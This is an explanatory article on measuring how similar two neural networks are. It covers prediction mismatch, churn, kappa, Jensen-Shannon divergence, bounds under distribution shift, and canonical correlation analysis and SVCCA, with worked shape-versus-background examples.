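# Measuring similarity between neural networks: prediction mismatch, canonical correlation analysis, and their limits

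## What it means to compare two networks

Neural network similarity measures give a number for how alike two trained neural networks are. A neural network is a function, for instance from an image to a label, whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the network's error (the "loss") on many examples with known answers. Two trained networks can have quite different weights and still classify the same images correctly. Most measures therefore compare what the networks compute on a shared set of inputs rather than comparing the weights directly.

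People compare networks for several practical reasons. An engineer who retrains a model on newer data, or compresses a large model into a small one, wants to know whether the new model still behaves like the old one. Someone who builds an ensemble, a group of networks that vote on the answer, wants members that do not all fail on the same inputs. Researchers who study learning compare a network with itself at different stages of training, or a wide network with a narrow one. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the available measures, lists all of these uses and several more.

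Comparing networks also has a scientific use, because much research looks inside a single trained network, and its findings are much more useful if other networks work the same way. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) ask whether networks with the same design learn similar things when training starts from different random weights, whether the layers of one design correspond to the layers of another, and how similar the results are when the same design learns from different data.

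### Layers, activations and outputs

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers into a new list, so a three-layer network computes f(x) = f₃(f₂(f₁(x))) for an input x. A layer consists of units called neurons, and the number a neuron produces for a given input is its activation. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

To compare hidden layers, a researcher runs n inputs through each network and records the activations of the neurons in one layer. If the layer has p neurons, the result is a matrix with n rows and p columns, called the layer's representation of those inputs. For 10,000 images and a layer of 512 neurons, the matrix has 10,000 rows and 512 columns. Each row holds the layer's activations for one image, and each column holds one neuron's activations for all the images. Layers that process images often arrange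 their activations in grids, which researchers usually flatten into a single row per image. The two layers may have different numbers of neurons, but the rows of both matrices must refer to the same inputs in the same order.

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, usually a probability. For a photograph, these might be 0.7 for "cow" and 0.3 for "camel". The predicted class is the one with the highest number, here "cow". A second network that gives 0.51 and 0.49 also predicts "cow", but with much less confidence. Comparing only the predicted classes, rather than the probabilities, misses this difference.

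### Training data, distribution shift and shortcuts

Developers normally split their data at random into a training set, which the network learns from, and a test set, which they use to measure its accuracy. Because the split is random, both sets come from the same distribution and share the same regularities, apart from sampling noise. A good test score therefore means that the network will do well on more data of the same kind. The network may still do poorly after a distribution shift, that is, when new data differ systematically from the training data.

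Shortcuts are the main reason this matters. A shortcut is an attribute of the input that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters broke the link between position and object, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes.

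A network could classify the original pictures by at least three rules, using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, which differed because the moons were smaller than the stars. Geirhos and colleagues note that no test on data from the same distribution can distinguish these rules. They also concede that which rule is the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder", since the training pictures give no reason to prefer shape over position.

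This also happens outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and relied largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia to make its predictions. They also report that networks which recognise cows on grassland can miss a cow on a beach.

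A network's mechanism is the set of attributes it relies on, together with the way it turns them into a prediction. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2023) uses the word in this sense, and its main example is the contrast between object shape and background. In most image collections, the background correlates with the type of object, so a network can use either shape or background to predict the right label. Networks that use shape and networks that use background can score equally well on such a collection, but only those that use shape are likely to keep working when the backgrounds change. Lubana and colleagues therefore do not treat the two kinds of network as equally useful.

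### Functional and representational similarity

Functional similarity is how alike two networks' outputs are on the same inputs. The simplest functional measure is prediction mismatch, the share of inputs on which the two networks predict different classes. Functional measures are easy to interpret because each output column has the same meaning in both networks. If column 3 is the score for "cow" in one network, it is also the score for "cow" in the other. Many of these measures need only inputs and outputs, so they also work on models whose internals are private.

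Representational similarity is how alike two networks' representations of the same inputs are. Each representation can be written as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. The numbering of neurons is arbitrary, so the seventh column of one matrix has no reason to correspond to the seventh column of the other. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with the weights that lead into and out of them, doesn't change the function the network computes. Subtracting one matrix from the other, cell by cell, would therefore show large differences between two networks that differ only in numbering.

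A representational measure has to ignore certain transformations, such as reordering the columns or rotating the axes. A measure is blind to a transformation if applying it to a representation leaves the score unchanged. Papers call such a measure "invariant", but that word also describes networks whose loss does not rise when some attribute of the input changes. Blindness that helps when comparing hidden layers would make no sense when comparing outputs. As Klabunde and colleagues note, a measure blind to reordering would count two outputs as equivalent if one put 100% on one class and the other put 100% on a different class.

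Researchers disagree about how many of the differences between two networks a similarity measure should ignore. Canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of two sets of neurons that correlate most, ignores many of them, and some other measures ignore fewer.

### How the two are related

Klabunde and colleagues state that if two networks give different outputs for the same inputs, their representations must be dissimilar at some layer, unless differences in the final classification layer fully account for the different outputs. If all their hidden layers matched and their final layers processed the result in the same way, the outputs would match too.

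Two networks can compute the same outputs with different hidden layers. For example, a two-layer network with no nonlinear steps has hidden layer h = W₁x and output W₂h, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. If we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the hidden layer becomes Qh, which may look nothing like h, but the output is still W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x. A similarity measure that is unaffected by invertible linear changes would not detect the difference between h and Qh.

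Hidden layers can also differ in ways that no such invariance accounts for. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out the full set of best solutions for two-layer linear networks. They found that the hidden layer can also carry information about parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the output weights ignore it or cancel it. In nonlinear networks, adding idle neurons with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights has the same effect.

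In one demonstration, they took a network with 1,024 hidden neurons trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and adjusted it until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images, laid out as a picture, looked like two elephants. The predicted class of every training image stayed the same.

We shouldn't expect ordinary training to produce elephants. Braun and colleagues constructed these solutions deliberately, and their analysis doesn't address how a network would reach one. They also prove that, in linear networks, the solutions most robust to random noise in the weights are much more constrained, because the training data alone determine how similar any two inputs are in the hidden layer. If training tends to favour such solutions, which they think is plausible, trained networks will resemble each other more than the algebra requires. The algebra still shows that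 two networks can produce the same outputs with different internal representations.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked what happens when two networks' outputs nearly match. They studied networks that compute class probabilities from the product of the last hidden layer with one vector per class, a family that includes standard classifiers and many language models. If two such networks give exactly the same probabilities on every input, and their hidden activations and class vectors span the whole space (which rules out idle neurons), then an invertible linear transformation maps the last hidden layer of one to that of the other.

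The guarantee can fail when the two networks' predictions differ even slightly. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of networks that use the same class vectors but assign them to different classes, so classes that are close together in one network are far apart in the other. As the class vectors grow longer, both networks become almost certain of the same answer for each input, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, shrinks towards zero. The hidden activations do not change, and no linear transformation relates those of one network to those of the other. This can happen with two classifiers that have both learned their training labels nearly perfectly. The same paper reports substantial dissimilarity between some networks that performed about equally well on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs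 in ten classes.

Klabunde and colleagues also write that seemingly similar representations can yield different outputs. This seems to conflict with *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026), which proves that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity, mostly because the two papers define similarity differently. Almudévar and Ortega call two representations similar only if they contain exactly the same information about the input, and functionally similar for a task if they contain the same information about the correct answer. Two representations with the same information about the input also have the same information about anything that can be computed from it, so under these definitions representational similarity implies functional similarity.

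Two networks may both keep everything the task needs but contain different information, because they discard different irrelevant details. Two layers contain the same information if an ideal decoder could extract the same things from both. The later layers of the two networks may still use that information differently and so make different predictions. A high score on a practical similarity measure does not guarantee that two layers contain the same information, since the measure may miss a difference that matters.

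Finally, similarity on one set of inputs does not guarantee similarity on another. High functional similarity may only mean that the inputs were easy enough for any competent network to get right. Klabunde and colleagues warn that data from outside the training distribution tend to amplify differences between outputs, so two networks that agree closely on the usual test set may agree much less on such data.

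### An example with shapes and backgrounds

We can calculate each measure by hand in a small artificial example. Every image has a shape s and a background b, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. For example, s could be cow (+1) or camel (−1), and b could be grass (+1) or sand (−1). The correct label is always the shape. In the training data, the background matches the shape (b = s) in 99% of the images.

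Network F predicts from the shape and ignores the background. Network G predicts from the background and ignores the shape.

| Shape s | Background b | Share of training images | Correct label | F predicts | G predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 49.5% | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | 49.5% | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.5% | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.5% | −1 | −1 | +1 |

F is right on every image, so its accuracy is 100%. G is right whenever background and shape match, so its accuracy is 99%. A test set from the same distribution gives the same figures, apart from sampling noise. These figures don't show how much worse G does when cows and camels stand on grass and sand equally often. F still scores 100% there, but G scores 50%, which is no better than chance. The only training images that distinguish the two are the one in a hundred where shape and background conflict. If the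 attributes matched perfectly, as in the pictures of stars and moons, no training image would distinguish the networks.

In the simplest version, each network has a single hidden neuron, whose activation is s in F and b in G, so each representation is one column of +1s and −1s. A useful variant of F adds a second hidden neuron with activation b and an outgoing weight of zero. This variant makes the same predictions as F by the same mechanism, but its representation contains everything in G's representation.

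F and G have different mechanisms by construction, and they behave differently when the backgrounds change. It is not obvious whether a similarity score measured on the training distribution would reveal this. That depends on how large the prediction mismatch between F and G is, how strongly their hidden layers correlate, and whether either number would look unusual compared with the scores of two networks that both rely on shape.

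## What prediction mismatch measures and what it guarantees

Networks F and G from the example above predict different classes on the training images where shape and background conflict, and on no others. Those images make up 1% of the training data, so the prediction mismatch between F and G is 1%. In general, for two networks f and g and inputs x drawn from some distribution,

d = the probability that f and g predict different classes for x.

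We can estimate d without correct labels by taking a sample of inputs and computing the share on which the two networks' predictions differ. Klabunde and colleagues list "disagreement", "churn", "jitter" and "Hamming prediction differences" as names for the same quantity.

Mismatch satisfies the triangle inequality. If f and g differ on 1% of inputs, and g and h on 2%, then f and h differ on at most 3%, because f and h can only differ where g differs from at least one of them. If a model is replaced ten times, and each replacement differs from the model before it on 1% of inputs, the last model may differ from the original on as many as 10%.

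### Names and early uses

"Prediction churn" is a term used in maintaining commercial models. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) defines it as the change in predictions when someone retrains a network after a minor change to the set-up, or no change at all. As a proxy for churn, its experiment used the average difference between two retrained networks' predicted probabilities. Codistillation, which trains copies of a network side by side and rewards them for matching each other's predictions, cut that difference by 35%.

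In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues count the predictions that change when a model is updated. They note that an update can improve overall performance and still flip individual predictions unexpectedly. To anticipate these changes, they study the whole set of models that perform almost as well as the current one, since any of them could replace it.

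Prediction mismatch counts every changed prediction, whether the change corrects an error or introduces one, and telling the two apart requires labels. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) separates out the "negative flips", inputs that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Suppose an update lowers the error rate from 6% to 5%. It might have corrected errors on 1% of the inputs and introduced none, or corrected errors on 5% and introduced errors on 4%. The accuracy gain is the same, but the mismatch is at least 9% in the second case.

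Mismatch can also show which individual predictions are likely to change if the network is retrained. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) proposes training a second network on a resampled version of the training data and checking where it disagrees with the first. On all eight held-out datasets, these disagreements predicted which answers would flip after further retraining better than the first network's own uncertainty did.

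Researchers who compress networks use a version of prediction mismatch that filters out some of the randomness of training. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) compares a population of pruned networks, which have had some of their weights removed, with a population of unpruned ones. It finds the class that each population predicts most often for each image, then identifies the images where the two classes differ. Comparing only one network of each kind would mix the effect of pruning with the ordinary variation between training runs.

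Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, applied a similar idea to a single network at successive points in its training. They recorded a "forgetting event" whenever the network's classification of a training example changed from correct to incorrect. Networks forgot some examples repeatedly and others never, and networks with different architectures forgot largely the same examples.

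If thousands of researchers tune their models against the same test set, some models should score well by luck, which makes the benchmark less useful over time. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, argue that this happens less than theory predicts because the models are too similar to count as thousands of separate attempts. Using a measure related to prediction mismatch, they calculated how often two models were both right or both wrong on the same image. They compared 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found an average of 85% over all 2,145 pairs. With the same accuracies but unrelated errors, the classifiers would have averaged 62%.

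This measure counts two models as agreeing when both are right or both are wrong, so it can be higher than one minus the mismatch. If one model calls a cow a camel and another calls it a horse, they count as agreeing even though their predictions differ. But when only one model is right, their predictions must differ, so the average mismatch between these ImageNet models was at least 15%.

### How error rates limit mismatch

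Let e₁ and e₂ be the error rates of two classifiers on the same distribution. If both are right about an input, they predict the same class. They can therefore only conflict on inputs where at least one of them errs, and those inputs make up at most e₁ + e₂ of the data. If exactly one of them errs, they must conflict, and this happens on at least |e₁ − e₂| of the data, since the worse classifier has that many errors the better one cannot match. Together,

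|e₁ − e₂| ≤ d ≤ min(1, e₁ + e₂).

Two binary classifiers with error rates of 5% each make 50 errors on 1,000 inputs. Their mismatch is 0 if they make the same 50 errors, and 10% if they share none, because they then disagree on 100 inputs. If their errors are independent, the probability that exactly one of them is wrong is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, so the expected mismatch is 9.5%. With more than two classes, the expected mismatch for independent errors is slightly higher, because two classifiers that are both wrong can pick different wrong answers.

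Any two classifiers with 5% error agree on at least 90% of inputs, whatever features they rely on. Two such models that agree on 91% of inputs share hardly more errors than chance would produce.

F and G are an extreme case. Their error rates on the training distribution are 0% and 1%, so the lower and upper limits on their mismatch are both 1%. Measuring the mismatch therefore adds no information beyond the two accuracies.

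### Corrections for accuracy and chance

Raw mismatch is hard to compare across pairs of networks because its possible range depends on their accuracy. One remedy is to divide the mismatch by the error rate of one of the two networks, a method Klabunde and colleagues credit to *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019). If both networks have the same error rate, and it is at most 50%, this error-corrected disagreement ranges from 0, when they make identical predictions, to 2, when they share no errors. If the error rates differ, the result depends on which one is used as the divisor. A symmetric alternative in Klabunde and colleagues' survey rescales the mismatch so that 0 is the lowest value the error rates allow and 1 is the highest.

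Cohen's kappa, a statistic first proposed for comparing human raters, corrects for something else. Two classifiers that both answer "healthy" for 95% of X-ray scans will often agree even if their answers have nothing to do with each other. Let pₑ be the agreement to expect from independent answers, which is the sum over classes of the share of inputs that the first network assigns to the class times the share that the second assigns to it. Then

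κ = 1 − d / (1 − pₑ).

In the X-ray case, pₑ = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. If the classifiers flag scans independently, their mismatch is only 9.5%, but kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement below chance gives a negative value.

The two kinds of correction can rank the same pairs in opposite orders. The table compares F and G with two invented pairs of classifiers. All the classifiers choose between two classes and predict each class half the time.

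| | Pair A | Pair B | F and G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates | 20% and 20% | 5% and 5% | 0% and 1% |
| Observed mismatch | 15% | 9% | 1% |
| Range the error rates allow | 0–40% | 0–10% | exactly 1% |
| Mismatch if errors were independent | 32% | 9.5% | 1% |
| Error-corrected disagreement | 0.75 | 1.8 | 1 (dividing by G's error rate) |
| Position within the allowed range | 0.375 | 0.9 | undefined |
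| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Pair B is more similar by raw mismatch and by kappa. Pair A is more similar by scores that account for accuracy, because its networks share most of their errors, while pair B's share almost none. Kappa misses this because it corrects for the agreement expected between two networks whose answers don't depend on the input, so two good classifiers get a high kappa simply by both being right. Kappa is the better correction when one class dominates, and error-based scores are better for measuring whether two networks fail on the same inputs.

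None of these corrections shows the difference between F and G. The error-corrected score is 1, or undefined if the formula divides by F's error rate, which is zero. The position within the range is also undefined, because the range's two endpoints are equal.

### Comparing full probabilities

The Jensen–Shannon divergence takes the networks' confidence into account, which mismatch ignores, by comparing their whole lists of probabilities. For one input, let p and q be the two networks' probabilities and m = (p + q)/2 their average. The divergence is

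JSD = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL(p‖m) = Σ p_c log(p_c / m_c)

and the sum runs over the classes c. It is 0 if the probabilities are equal and at most log 2, about 0.69, if they have no class in common. Averaging over inputs gives a score for the pair of networks.

For the photograph from the previous section, one network gives 0.7 for "cow" and 0.3 for "camel", and the other gives 0.51 and 0.49. Both predict "cow", so there is no mismatch, but the divergence is about 0.019. If the first network had instead given 0.49 and 0.51, the predicted classes would differ, but the divergence would fall to about 0.0002 because the two networks' probabilities would be almost the same. If both networks always assign probability 1 to a single class, each input contributes either 0 or log 2, so the average divergence is d × log 2 and gives no information beyond d.

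*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn on an input becomes less likely as both models grow more confident. To see why, let confidence be the top class's lead in probability over the runner-up. Suppose the first network prefers cow to camel by at least γ₁, and the second prefers camel to cow by at least γ₂. Their probabilities for these two classes must then differ by at least γ₁ + γ₂ in total. Networks whose probabilities differ by less than that must predict the same class.

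Whether the finer score is more useful in practice depends on the task. In *Beyond Top-Class Agreement*, Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2023) tried to estimate, without labels, how many errors each of 19 image classifiers would make on images degraded by fog, blur or altered brightness. Their method extrapolates from how much pairs of models disagree on clean and on degraded images. The Jensen–Shannon divergence gave a closer estimate than mismatch on 15 of 22 kinds of degradation where the relation between clean and degraded disagreement was strongly linear. But over all degradations of CIFAR-10, including those where the relation was weak, its median percentage error was about twice that of mismatch. It was better than mismatch at telling degraded images from clean ones.

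### What a finite sample can rule out

Suppose two networks agree on all of 10,000 test images. The true mismatch need not be zero. If it is d, and the images are independent draws, the probability of seeing no conflict in n images is (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For n = 10,000, that is 0.03%. A larger true mismatch would have produced at least one conflict more than 95% of the time, so we can say with 95% confidence that the true mismatch is below 0.03%. A service that handles a million images a day could still have about 300 conflicts among them.

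The 0.03% limit applies to an average over the distribution that supplied the images, and the disagreements may all fall in one small group. If cows on sand make up 0.02% of the photographs, two networks could disagree about every one of them and stay within the limit. A sample of 10,000 would contain about two such photographs, and quite possibly none. The limit is also no longer guaranteed if the share of such photographs grows.

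### What carries over to new data

How much the mismatch can grow depends on how much more common the new data make the inputs on which the networks conflict. Let P(x) be the probability of input x under the old distribution and Q(x) its probability under the new one. The mismatch on the new data is the total probability, under Q, of the inputs where the networks conflict. Each of those terms can be rewritten:

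d_new = Σ Q(x) = Σ [Q(x)/P(x)] · P(x) ≤ r · Σ P(x) = r · d_old,

where every sum runs over the conflicting inputs and r is the largest value of the density ratio Q(x)/P(x). For continuous data, integrals replace the sums. The derivation makes no assumption about the networks, so it holds for any pair of classifiers.

In the example with shapes and backgrounds, suppose the new data combine the two attributes independently, so that each of the four combinations makes up 25% of the images. Where shape and background match, the ratio is 25/49.5, about 0.5. Each combination where they conflict made up 0.5% of the training images, so its ratio is 25/0.5 = 50. This is the largest ratio, so the bound is 50 × 1% = 50%. The actual mismatch is also 50%, because F and G disagree on exactly the images whose share grew the most. No general bound based only on r and the old mismatch can be tighter than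 this one.

If shape and background always match in training, the conflicting combinations have probability zero there. The mismatch between F and G is then exactly 0 on the training data but 50% on the new data. The ratio is infinite, so the training mismatch gives no bound on the mismatch on the new data.

The bound is useful when a shift only changes the proportions of known groups. Suppose one hospital's share of the scans rises from 2% to 40%, no other hospital's share grows by a larger factor, and the distribution of scans within each hospital stays the same. The largest ratio is then 20, so two models that disagree on 0.1% of the old scans will disagree on at most 2% of the new ones. The ratio is infinite if a hospital supplied no scans before, as was the case for the pneumonia classifier.

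The ratio r also multiplies sampling error. If two networks never disagree on ten thousand test images, the upper limit on their mismatch is 0.03%, which becomes 1.5% if r = 50. When r is above roughly 3,300, the bound exceeds 100% and is useless. For photographs or text, r is usually unknown and can easily be very large, because a new camera or writing style produces inputs that were very rare under the old distribution.

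If the mismatch on the new data, d_new, is known to be small, then replacing the first model with the second also can't raise the error rate there by much. The second model can be wrong only where the first is wrong or where the two disagree, so its error rate is at most the first model's plus d_new. If the first model does badly on the new data, a low mismatch means the second does badly too.

### From outputs to hidden layers

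So far the guarantees concern predictions alone. The result of Nielsen and colleagues that equal probabilities imply linearly related hidden layers goes further, and it rests on a short calculation. In the networks they study, the last hidden layer turns an input x into a vector h(x) with M entries, each class y has a vector v_y, and the probability of class y is proportional to exp(h(x)·v_y). Comparing class y with a fixed reference class y₀ gives

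log [p(y|x) / p(y₀|x)] = h(x)·(v_y − v_y₀).

If a second network gives the same probabilities, its equation has the same left-hand side, so the two right-hand sides are equal. Stacking M of these equalities gives L h(x) = L′ h′(x), where the rows of L are the differences between class vectors in the first network, and L′ and h′ are the corresponding quantities in the second. If the M differences are linearly independent, L has an inverse and h(x) = L⁻¹L′ h′(x). The same matrix, L⁻¹L′, therefore maps the second network's hidden layer to the first's for every input.

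The condition on L requires M independent differences, which take at least M + 1 classes. GPT-2, an early language model, can satisfy it because it chooses among about 50,000 possible next tokens, far more than the number of neurons in its last layer. An image classifier with ten classes and 512 neurons in its last hidden layer cannot satisfy it, because ten classes give at most nine independent differences. Identical outputs would then determine at most nine directions of the layer and leave at least 503 undetermined.

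The calculation also applies to each input separately, so if two networks give equal probabilities only on inputs like the training data, it relates their hidden layers only on those inputs.

Predicting the same classes is a much weaker condition than assigning the same probabilities, and the constructed pairs from the previous section show that even nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar hidden layers. As Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the class vectors from 3 to 18 units, the average KL divergence between the outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the hidden layers, which would be 1 for linearly related layers, never exceeded 0.001.

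The KL divergence misses the difference because it weights each class by its probability. If one network gives "spaceship" a probability of 0.00001 for a photograph of a cat and the other gives it 0.000000001, the effect on the divergence is negligible. But the hidden layer has to reproduce the logarithms of these probabilities, which differ by about 9.

Nielsen and colleagues therefore built a distance from log probabilities, including those of very unlikely classes. It rescales the two networks' log probabilities and measures how much the gap between them varies across inputs and across classes. They prove that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the last hidden layers, on a scale from 0 to 1 and after a suitable linear change of axes, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of neurons in the layer. This bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for a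 layer of two neurons and about 0.001 for one of 512.

The researchers also trained a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10 twice, giving it a last hidden layer of two neurons so that they could plot it. In one run, the cluster of trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in the other between the automobiles and the horses. The test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was 0.55 and the new distance about 1.55. The KL divergence between the two networks was also large, at about 1.1, so the paper relies on its construction to show that networks with nearly identical outputs can have unrelated hidden layers.

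There is some evidence that wider networks are more similar to each other. The same researchers trained twenty networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 neurons per layer, on an artificial task with points in a plane. The wider networks had closer output distributions, as measured by the new distance, and more similar hidden layers.

*Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) tests whether outputs can at least identify which of several known networks produced them. The study used 20 vision networks and a task in which people pick the odd one out of three pictures. Avitan and Golan first fitted a linear transformation to each network's last representational layer so that it reproduced human choices as well as possible. They then used one network at a time to generate artificial choices as noisy as human ones, refitted all 20 networks to these choices,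 and checked which network best predicted held-out choices. The network that had generated the choices predicted them best less than 80% of the time, even with millions of choices to fit. Guessing would have been right 5% of the time, so the outputs do carry information about the representation. But refitting lets a network with a different internal geometry imitate the one that generated the choices. The errors were also systematic, with some networks regularly giving the best predictions for choices they had not generated.

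Braun and colleagues can be more exact because their networks are simpler. They assume two-layer linear networks with a hidden layer at least as wide as the smaller of the input and the output, and weights that reach the lowest possible squared error on the training data. They assume nothing about the structure of the data or how training found the weights. They then ask which further requirements on a network would determine its hidden layer.

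Robustness to noise in the input does not constrain the hidden layer. With input weights W₁ and output weights W₂, such noise raises the expected loss in proportion to the squared size of the product W₂W₁. That product is the function the whole network computes, so the increase is the same however that function is split into two layers. Robustness to noise in the weights does constrain the hidden layer, because the loss this noise adds grows with the size of the hidden activations and of the output weights separately, which penalises hidden activity that serves no purpose.

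The effect partly holds in nonlinear networks. Braun and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits from eight random starting points and rewrote them without changing their function, for example by adding idle neurons or rescaling existing ones. The rewritten networks lost accuracy faster than the originals when noise was added to their weights. Those with duplicated neurons lost less accuracy than the other rewritten networks, because the noise averages out across the duplicates.

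Even the solutions most robust to weight noise are fixed only on the training inputs. Suppose that shape s and background b always match in training, and that a linear network computes w_s·s + w_b·b. It fits the data perfectly whenever w_s + w_b = 1. F, with weights (1, 0), and G, with weights (0, 1), are two of infinitely many such solutions. On every training image, F's hidden activation, s, equals G's, b. After the same rescaling of their hidden neuron, both networks belong to the family most robust to weight noise, but they give opposite answers for a cow on sand.

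Selecting for robustness to input noise would pick neither of them. It favours the smallest weights that fit, (½, ½), and a network with these weights outputs 0 whenever shape and background conflict. Braun and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear networks. How well a solution can do on a second dataset depends on how it treats input directions that never varied in the first, and the hidden activations recorded on the first dataset contain no information about that.

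## How canonical correlation analysis compares hidden layers

The numbering of hidden neurons is arbitrary, so neuron 7 in one network need not correspond to neuron 7 in another. A natural first idea is to pair each neuron in one network with the neuron in the other whose activations correlate most strongly with its own.

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, matched neurons across four networks of the same design, trained on ImageNet from different random weights. All four were about 59% accurate. In the first layer, the correlation between a neuron and its best match in another network ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3, so some neurons had an almost exact match and others had no close counterpart. Correlations were often much lower when two neurons could not share a match. The researchers suggest this could happen if, for example, one network represents human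 faces with six neurons and another with five. One of the six would then have no match, even though the two groups may carry the same information.

*Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) looked for matching groups of neurons instead of matching pairs. Two groups match if each neuron in either group is close to a weighted sum of the neurons in the other. The paper found almost no matches between single neurons or small groups, even in layers close to the input or the output. Whole layers close to the output did match, which the paper attributes to their alignment with the output. Late layers may therefore look alike only because the networks give the same answers.

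Li and colleagues also found that groups of neurons in different networks span similar low-dimensional spaces, although the individual neurons differ. That finding suggests comparing the spaces directly.

### The calculation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is a statistical method that Harold Hotelling published in 1936. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) applied it to deep networks. The paper treats a neuron as a vector of its outputs, one per input, and a layer as the subspace spanned by its neurons' vectors, which contains every weighted sum of those vectors. CCA measures how closely two such subspaces line up.

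Let X and Y be the two representations, with one row per input, and let p₁ be the number of neurons in the narrower layer. If no neuron is an exact weighted sum of the others, the calculation has four steps:

1. Center both matrices by subtracting each column's mean from that column.
2. Replace the columns of each matrix with an orthonormal basis, that is, a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same subspace. Call the results Q_X and Q_Y.
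3. Compute the singular values of the product Q_XᵀQ_Y. These are the canonical correlations ρ₁ ≥ ρ₂ ≥ …, and each lies between 0 and 1.
4. Average the p₁ correlations, or their squares.

Step 3 works because every weighted sum of the centered neurons in X has the form Q_X a for some vector a, and every weighted sum in Y has the form Q_Y b. If a and b have length 1, the correlation between the two sums is aᵀ(Q_XᵀQ_Y)b. Its maximum is the largest singular value of Q_XᵀQ_Y. Each later singular value is the highest correlation between sums that are uncorrelated with the pairs already found.

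Here is a small case with four inputs and two neurons per layer.

| Input | x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 |

Centering turns the columns into (1, 0, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1, 0) for X, and (1, 1, −1, −1) and (7, −7, −1, 1) for Y. The columns of each matrix are already perpendicular, so step 2 only has to divide them by their lengths, which are √2, √2, 2 and 10. The product Q_XᵀQ_Y is then

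| | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| x₂ | 0.71 | −0.42 |

These four entries are also the ordinary correlations between individual neurons, and none exceeds 0.71. But the singular values, which are the canonical correlations, are 1 and 0.6. The sum x₁ + x₂ is (3, 3, 1, 1), which is y₁ plus a constant, so the two correlate perfectly. The difference x₁ − x₂ correlates with y₂ at 0.6. The mean canonical correlation is 0.8, and the mean of the squares is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68.

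Kornblith and colleagues show that the mean of the squared canonical correlations is the share of the variance in Q_X that a linear regression on Y can explain.

### Removing or downweighting noise

Step 2 gives every direction in a layer the same length, however little the layer's activations vary along it. Suppose two neurons differ only by a tiny amount of noise. Their orthonormal basis contains one vector for what they share and another for the noise, and plain CCA counts both equally.

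Raghu and colleagues illustrate the problem with three imaginary layers. Layer A has 50 dimensions. Layers B and C each have 200, of which 50 align perfectly with A. The other 150 are noise in B, but in C they are useful and different from those in A. CCA finds 50 correlations of 1 both between A and B and between A and C, although A captures everything useful in B and misses most of what is useful in C.

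Their solution, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), first finds the directions along which each layer varies most (its principal components). It keeps enough of them to explain 99% of the variance and drops the rest before applying CCA. If the noise in B is weak, this cuts B to about 50 directions and leaves C with about 200. The average correlation with A is still 1 for both, because the formula divides by the size of the smaller layer, but the number of remaining directions now distinguishes B from C. The step can also change the score. If B's noise is unrelated to C, plain CCA gives B and C a mean correlation of 50/200 = 0.25. After the noise is removed, B's 50 remaining directions all correlate perfectly with C, so the mean is 1.

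*SVCCA* gives two versions of the 99% rule. The main text refers to variance, which is proportional to the square of a singular value, but the formula in the appendix adds up the singular values without squaring them. With singular values of 10 and 1, the larger one accounts for 99% of the sum of squares but only 91% of the plain sum, so the main text's rule would keep one direction and the appendix's would keep both.

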